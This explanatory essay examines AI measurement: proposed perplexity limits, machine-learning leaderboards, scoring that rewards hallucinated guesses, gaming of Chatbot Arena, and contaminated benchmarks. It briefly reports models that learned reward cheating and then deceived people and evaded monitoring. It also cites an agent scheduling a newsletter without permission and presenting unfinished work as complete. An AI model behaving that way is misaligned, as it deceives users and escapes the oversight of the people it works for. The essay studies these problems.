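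Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for results such as working code. Companies can change the figure by changing how they train and test a model. And a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

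oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's first objection is hard to dispute for these models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss had changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models had improved enormously. Loss has since been falling quickly again, so it may now capture more of the progress than it did in 2024.

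The objection about reinforcement learning is the multitask problem in reverse. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that an employer can encourage one task by removing the reward for a competing one. A limit on loss removes much of the reward for better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same chips and researchers, so developers would probably move some of these to reinforcement learning. How much risk this adds depends on how well reinforcement learning can substitute for better pretraining. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that it once substituted very well, but developers may already have made the easiest gains.

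Moving effort would also do more harm here if reinforcement learning is the riskier kind of training. It rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to cheat if the reward is flawed. According to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

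A company gaming a limit on its model's score would try to make the score worse without making the model much less useful, whereas companies on a leaderboard want better scores. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), a company trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would easily notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick or struggle to say whether an unusual training method counted as gaming.

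Scores can also differ without anyone gaming them. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on the four kinds of Goodhart failure, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 pieces scores 0.90 per piece and the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69. Anthropic would therefore seem much closer to a common limit. Supporters of the proposal replied that this was easy to correct. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage, and that any limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient.

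The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress beyond pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan offered to share data and proposed tracking several things, including overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. If developers could agree on how to measure these, it would be harder to get around a limit by shifting effort to work that isn't measured.

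Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults. They argue that a limit that misses part of the problem is incomplete, but harmful only if it crowds out better limits, and that developers could amend the standard as people found ways around it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the limit, or a competitor that stole the methods, could use them all at once and make up much of the lost time. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

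## What leaderboards did to machine learning research

Nobody knows how developers would behave under a common limit on perplexity, because they have only begun to discuss such limits. Their behaviour on leaderboards is much better documented, because researchers have competed over published test scores for decades in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples.

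### A shared dataset and a hidden test

A machine learning benchmark starts with a collection of examples that have known answers, such as photographs of dogs labelled by breed. The organisers split the collection into a training set and a test set. Competitors can use the training set however they like to develop their programs. The organisers then run each program on the test set, which it hasn't seen, and publish the share of answers it got right. A program that has only memorised the training photographs will do badly.

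In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. It needs public training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who keeps the test data secret. Donoho considers it the crucial and unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling.

Benchmarks date from the late 1950s, but they became central only after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes how government funders introduced benchmarks to machine learning to measure more accurately what their grants were buying. The best published score on a benchmark is called the state of the art. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating it has become the "iron rule" of machine learning,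 and researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it does so.

### The case for competing on scores

Scientists who wanted to check a colleague's computation used to reconstruct it from the published paper, which often left out steps. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, recalls that experienced researchers therefore distrusted almost everyone else's results. Machine learning researchers can now download another team's data and code, rerun the experiment within minutes and try to improve it. A leaderboard gives them a reason to do this, since they all want to raise the same number. Donoho argues that the field advanced so quickly because it combined shared data, shared code and open competition. In the million-dollar Netflix Challenge, by contrast, most teams did not share their code, so others could not build on it.

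Leaderboards also make reputation matter less. U.S. News had to ask professors and judges what they thought of law schools they barely knew, whereas a famous laboratory and an unknown student take the same benchmark test. Koch and colleagues add that well-funded institutions can pay to build a dataset that everyone uses, and that the field can judge a new method without waiting for peer review or agreeing on a theory.

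Progress was fast, but it is hard to say how much of it leaderboards caused. Donoho suggests that if deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had not taken off in 2012, competition could have produced similar gains with another technique. Earlier competitions had greatly improved the recognition of faces, fingerprints and voices using older methods. But Donoho estimates that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived, and nobody can rerun the 2010s with the same computers but without leaderboards. He also concedes that some competitions are so close that random tweaks can win by luck.

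The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, though he accepts nearly everything critics say about them, including that they narrow research and invite gaming. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers put test sets on the internet and used them repeatedly. According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, and this reuse should have made the results worthless.

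Hardt argues that the system worked anyway because the order of the models was reliable, even though their scores were not. In the 2010s the main benchmark for image recognition was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models that did better on it generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers later built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it, the models ranked in the same order. But accuracy varied even between similar datasets. Someone who used the leaderboard to choose a method was therefore probably choosing well, but had no reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

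### State-of-the-art chasing

Even a leaderboard that ranks models correctly can lead researchers to work on the wrong things. By 2020, many researchers in the field were complaining about state-of-the-art chasing, which is research aimed mainly at beating the best published score on a benchmark. Most of the evidence about it predates ChatGPT.

Peer reviewers encouraged researchers to chase leaderboard results. Some treated a state-of-the-art result as a condition for publication, as Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) note in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. The Association for Computational Linguistics has since warned its reviewers that such a result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution.

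Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and marked every quality that the authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96. Only 15 gave an argument connecting the work to a need in society, and 98 did not mention that the work might do harm, although some papers were about identifying people in images or swapping faces. Efficiency appeared in 84, but usually as a way to build bigger models rather than to save resources.

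These papers show what their authors thought would impress reviewers, which may differ from why they did the work. Leaderboards were also not the only influence. The share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade, and companies would want accurate models even without rankings.

Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers had concentrated on a few datasets. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, a measure that economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets with an average of x̄ uses each, then

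G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

and a correction for small samples multiplies this by n/(n − 1). For example, a task with four datasets, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, has a corrected coefficient of 0.60. That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in research on language.

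Many researchers also used datasets made for other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on image generation tested their models on datasets designed for that task. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses, which gave them considerable influence over what the field worked on.

Some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, because researchers can compare methods only if they use the same test, and some datasets are too expensive for most universities to build. But researchers kept creating new datasets, which others used less than the established ones. This is what one would expect if researchers want to beat a well-known score, which a new dataset doesn't have.

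A leaderboard also leaves out much of what users want from a model. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) describes a hypothetical language task on which a simple method gets 78% right, a better one 81% and a very large model 92%. Many users might prefer a small, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not take first place, so the leaderboard gives researchers no reason to build it. Most leaderboards for language tasks did not account for models' size, speed or energy use. In 2020 GPT-3 had the best results on several tasks, although it was far too large for most researchers to reproduce.

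The leaderboards of the time weakened the incentive to save computing resources, but people still built more efficient models because users wanted them. One of these, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the model it was based on, and kept 97% of its language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards publish each model's resource use and let users decide how much weight to give each measure, much as Jeffrey Stake's Ranking Game did for law schools.

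Competition for the top score also made experiments less trustworthy. By 2018 researchers were warning that results were improving faster than standards of evidence, and that this had slowed progress in some areas. A common problem was unequal tuning. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as how quickly it adjusts to each example. If they try hundreds of settings for their own method and only a few for an older one, their method may win even if the two are equally good. When other researchers repeated some of these comparisons, they found no clear winner. The original researchers had raised the score without improving the method, though they may have believed they had improved it.

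### Leaderboards for language models

Recent work suggests that leaderboards are a less reliable guide to language models than they were to image models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that generative AI breaks the assumptions behind traditional benchmarks, and proposes organised competitions as the new standard. Hardt describes one problem with testing language models, which is that they learn from huge collections of web pages, so outsiders can't tell how much material similar to the test a model has already seen. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more of it. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. When researchers tried this, benchmarks that had previously ranked the models differently produced largely the same ranking.

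Language models can attempt almost any task, so many benchmarks rank them on combined results from many tasks. The other difficulty is that adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order at the top, as Hardt notes. Suppose a ranking averages models' positions on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so A leads with an average position of 1.4 against 1.6. Model C then joins the ranking. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

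The rewards for a high score have grown. A researcher who beat the state of the art could expect a published paper. Chief executives now report their companies' scores to shareholders, including results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One smaller company's results on reasoning benchmarks shook global stock markets just before Hardt was writing. Campbell's law predicts that such high stakes will corrupt the scores, and companies' private testing on Chatbot Arena and overfitting to test sets have both raised that concern. A scoring rule can also make models worse even when everyone follows it honestly.

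### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes give false answers that sound plausible, which researchers call hallucination. When a user asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages hallucination. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

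Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if the model is picking someone's birthday at random.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the testers choose. Answering then earns, on average,

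p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious one declines to answer the remaining 40. The guesser answers them all with a 10% chance of being right each time, so on average it gets 4 more right and 36 wrong.

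| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses ranks higher although it has no additional knowledge. The two models tie when the threshold equals the 10% chance that a guess is right.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. Some exams for people, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT, have published a penalty for wrong answers. Developers who don't know the penalty have to guess how cautious to make a model, but if the instructions state it, a single model can adjust and do well under any threshold.

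Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They conclude that adding separate tests for hallucination won't solve the problem, because a model that learns to decline to answer when unsure will do better on those tests but lose points on most of the others. They argue that the main benchmarks have to change too.

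The algebra is sound, but it describes a model built to maximise these scores, and the paper doesn't measure how hard developers try to do that. Guessing also has at least two other causes that changing the benchmarks would not remove. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that later training on people's ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

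### A test that penalises wrong answers

The testing firm Artificial Analysis released a benchmark with a penalty two months after that paper. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, since declining is better than being wrong. The main score is

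100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that followed this rule would have an expected score of at least zero. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Most of the models evidently answered many questions they were more likely to get wrong than right.

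Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. The table shows four of the first results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
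| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 tied for first place on right answers but, with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got fewer than half as many right. The order of these models depends heavily on the size of the penalty, and setting it at 1 point is a judgement about users' needs. Someone looking for ideas to check might want a lower penalty, and a doctor looking up a dose would want a much higher one.

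More capable models did not reliably guess less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did better on the main score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, two models that were more capable in general. How often a model guesses therefore seems to depend partly on how its developer trained it.

Anthropic's two models in the table have comparatively low hallucination rates, which shows that a developer can build models that guess less. The benchmark can't have been the reason, because the models came out first. If rates fall in later rounds, developers may be responding to customers who dislike false answers rather than to the benchmark. A developer can also easily lower a model's hallucination rate by having it decline more questions, including some it would have got right, so the rate means little without the share of right answers. Stronger evidence would be a developer's own account of how it rewards "I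 don't know" in training, or similar falls in guessing on tests that do not penalise it. Developers also had fairly little incentive to respond at first, because Artificial Analysis did not include AA-Omniscience in its overall index for comparing models when the test came out.

Models can learn to decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward made wrong answers considerably less common without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. But even a small loss of right answers can lower a developer's rank on a leaderboard that counts nothing else.

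## Selective submission and tuning to the test

A developer can rise on a leaderboard without making a better model. It can enter several versions and publish only the best result, or tune a model to one test's questions and the kinds of answers that score well on it. Both practices resemble how researchers chased state-of-the-art results in the 2010s, but much more money is now at stake.

Researchers have studied these tactics most closely on Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Some safety graders also use the ranks to choose which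 companies to grade.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, A should win 75% of its votes against B, and B should win 67% against C. A should also win 86% against C, even if no one has ever compared the two directly. Arena estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most likely.

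The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in strength. A model that leads its rival by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, while a 10-point lead should give it only 51.4%.

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, which may not be better. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction for this. It added differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to its statistical model to estimate how much of an AI model's score came from style.

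### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in too few votes.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten between January and March. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

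Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model can record every question Arena's visitors send to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models. When Singh and colleagues tested three private variants instead of one, the share of Arena's questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

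Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data or code had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. But the study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it let any developer test as many variants as its systems could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI had tested.

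The study had called the testing policy "unstated". LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. That promise suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear, so a small laboratory could have had the same rights as Google without knowing it.

Arena's treatment of older models caused a different problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The mix of questions was also changing, including a rise in Russian questions from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed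 the order of the others.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model to Arena, each copy's score will differ from the model's true score because Arena collects a limited number of votes. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that all ten are too low is only 1 in 1,024, so the highest score is almost certainly too high.

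If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 27 is about 2 standard deviations above it. For a model that wins about half of its n votes, one standard deviation is roughly 347/√n points, assuming its opponents' strengths are already well known. The table gives the average inflation in points.

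| Votes per copy | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In LMArena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each inflated the score by about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. A model with an 11-point lead would win fewer than 52% of votes, so the lead would hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot. It can still matter on a leaderboard where several models have nearly the same score.

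Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. It was right, since margins that wide imply an average gap of about 12 points between identical copies. But a developer that can withdraw the lower score and publish the higher one still ranks four places higher because of that noise.

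New public votes reduce the inflation. If a model's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes and the model then receives 3,000 public ones, the average error in the combined score falls to about 6.5 points. If Arena discarded the private votes and used only the public ones, the inflation would disappear.

### When the variants really differ

Developers usually finish training with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and testing can help them find the best one. Some of the top scorer's lead over the others therefore reflects a real difference in ability.

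If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the voting error has a standard deviation of 6, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. The best of ten variants will then score about 15 points above the average variant. Of that lead, 8²/10², or 64%, is real. The developer has found a model that is about 10 points better than average, and the other 5 or so points are luck.

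*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, argued that Singh and colleagues had mixed up these two effects. Their paper's simulation figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. Gains that large would require true scores to vary far more than the voting error, so most of the gain would come from choosing a variant that voters really preferred. The note is right on this point, and it adds that finding the best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

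Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. A gap that wide would be unusual for identical models, so visitors probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

Even a real gain in votes may not mean a better model. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Arena's voters favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A company that tests 27 variants may find the one that best suits those voters, and that variant's score will stay high as new votes arrive.

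### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of its Maverick model took second place on the leaderboard. Meta had customised that version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to win human preferences, and it differed from the Maverick model that the public could download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers, and added the public version to the leaderboard. It wrote that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechCrunch reported that month that the public version entered the leaderboard in about 32nd place.

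Luck can't explain a fall of some 30 places. Visitors preferred the experimental model's answers, so its score measured their preferences accurately, but people who read the leaderboard took it as a score for the model Meta released. Customising a chatbot to please its users is an ordinary part of product development. It became gaming when Meta published the score with the release and didn't clearly state that the two models differed.

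The episode drew attention to private testing just before Singh and colleagues published their study. Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model that a developer released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison objected that a developer could still use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the other variants' scores.

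### Training on Arena's data

A developer with many Arena questions can also train on them. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one of Cohere's smaller models for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training material. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena questions against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

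| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models can overfit to Arena, learning the peculiarities of the test at the expense of more general ability.

LMArena replied that the experiment could not support a claim about the leaderboard because no people had voted in it. The 500-question test, ArenaHard, ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do (a correlation of 98.6%). But a test that matches voters' rankings of existing models may stop matching them once developers train for it.

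The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting. Training on Arena's conversations may well make a model more helpful in conversation without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry. A better comparison would have used conversations from people who had never visited Arena.

Arena's questions give better reason to suspect overfitting. In 197,217 conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a developer with plenty of recent data would have seen some of next month's test. Arena's visitors also have unusual interests. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, so a model tuned to their questions may do less well with other users.

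### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time. Arena did neither, but made several smaller changes. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

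The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is broader. The score of any privately tested model is now preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, even if the developer tested only that variant. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A version dated 30 April 2026 still let developers choose the standing instructions their public models received, but the later version leaves this out.

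These rules guard well against a repeat of the Llama 4 episode and fairly well against lucky scores. They do much less to limit tuning, because developers can still test many variants in private, receive the conversations from those tests and release whichever variant voters like best. Readers still can't see how many variants a developer tested to get a score.

Arena has also made uncertainty easier to see by now showing a "rank spread" beside each model's position. A model's best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest, and its worst rank is calculated the opposite way. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. The two copies of Aya Vision 8B would have tied, although a company can still quote the single rank in a press release.

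### A ranker paid by the companies it ranks

Arena became a company in April 2025. In September it began selling evaluations, which give AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to their models. The Next Web reported that annualised revenue from this service reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue could fall quickly if they left.

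Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. By October it was raising another $200 million, and Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) put its value at $3.1 billion.

Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, much as the World Bank sought capital from governments it ranked in *Doing Business*. No evidence has emerged that Arena changed a score for a customer. When it launched the service, it promised to use the same methodology for all models and to offer nonprofits flexible prices. Outsiders can check its ranking code and the part of its voting data that it publishes.

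A more likely problem is that the service helps paying customers tune their models to Arena's voters. The Next Web reports that Arena competes for the same budgets as companies that hire people to rate answers during training. In 2025 critics complained that large developers received more of Arena's data than others did. Arena now sells analysis of that data, so developers with more money can presumably still learn more about what its voters like.

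Arena has meanwhile stopped relying only on votes. In July 2026 it introduced rankings by automated judges trained on past votes, and in October it added an Alignment Index that rates AI agents on safety. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists three failures that the index measures: taking unauthorised actions, attributing to users choices they didn't make, and presenting unfinished work as complete.

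The index first relied on users to object when an agent misbehaved. Since November, models from several companies have read each sampled session in full, and the index counts a failure if most of them agree that one occurred. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled, and the agent schedules it without permission. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, the new method finds more failures, including some that users had not noticed, but ranks the tested models in much the same order. A leaderboard based only on users' votes would also miss failures that users don't notice.

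### Reused test sets

Most benchmarks, unlike Arena, use the same questions for years. Two studies from 2019 found that this reuse caused surprisingly little distortion in their rankings.

Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of photographs for ImageNet, following the original method as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had spent years fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they did not.

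Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a study of 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. During a competition, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle decides the final places on another part, and entrants don't see those scores until the end. In most competitions the two sets of scores were close, so repeated submissions had done little to distort the scores entrants could see.

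These results are good evidence that a test can stay reliable after people compete on it. But Kaggle's entrants got only a score from each attempt, whereas developers on Arena can read the questions. The test may also have been in the language models' training data, as Hardt warned.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both, so the leak of test problems had helped some models more than others.

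The same trouble was more serious in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that was for a time the main test of AI coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These two faults make each other worse, because when a check accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has memorised the original solution has an advantage over one that works out its own.

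Scores also depend on the software that presents the task to the model and manages its tools and memory. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified score for its o1 model, which produced a much lower figure. He concluded that OpenAI had gamed the benchmark by changing how it ran the test, though he allowed that the changes might be justifiable. If customers use similar software, the higher score could be a fair estimate of the performance they will get, but it still can't be compared with scores that other models got without the same software.

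Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments, can depend heavily on the setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

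Both scores are far above those from March, when the best models scored below 1%. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, beating Astra when both used the same software. Comparing that 79% with Astra's 100%, which came from a different setup, would have put Astra ahead.

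## Whether accountability indices changed technology companies

Some public scorecards, often called accountability indices, rate technology companies rather than AI models. Nonprofits and university researchers have used them to grade internet, phone and AI companies on how they treat users and how much they reveal about their products. Some of these indices are older than the AI Safety Index, so there has been more time to see what they changed.

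A company can respond to an index by disclosing more, by changing its policy or by changing its practice. For example, governments sometimes order phone companies to shut down their networks. A company discloses more if it publishes the number of orders it receives, changes its policy if it tells its lawyers to challenge unlawful orders, and changes its practice if the lawyers then do so. Most indices rely on published documents, so they provide little evidence of practice.

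### Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) published its first Corporate Accountability Index in 2015. The index now covers more than 300 aspects of company policy that affect human rights, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025). RDR's *Explore the data* groups the indicators under governance, freedom of expression and privacy. One governance indicator covers whether a company assesses how its targeted advertising affects human rights.

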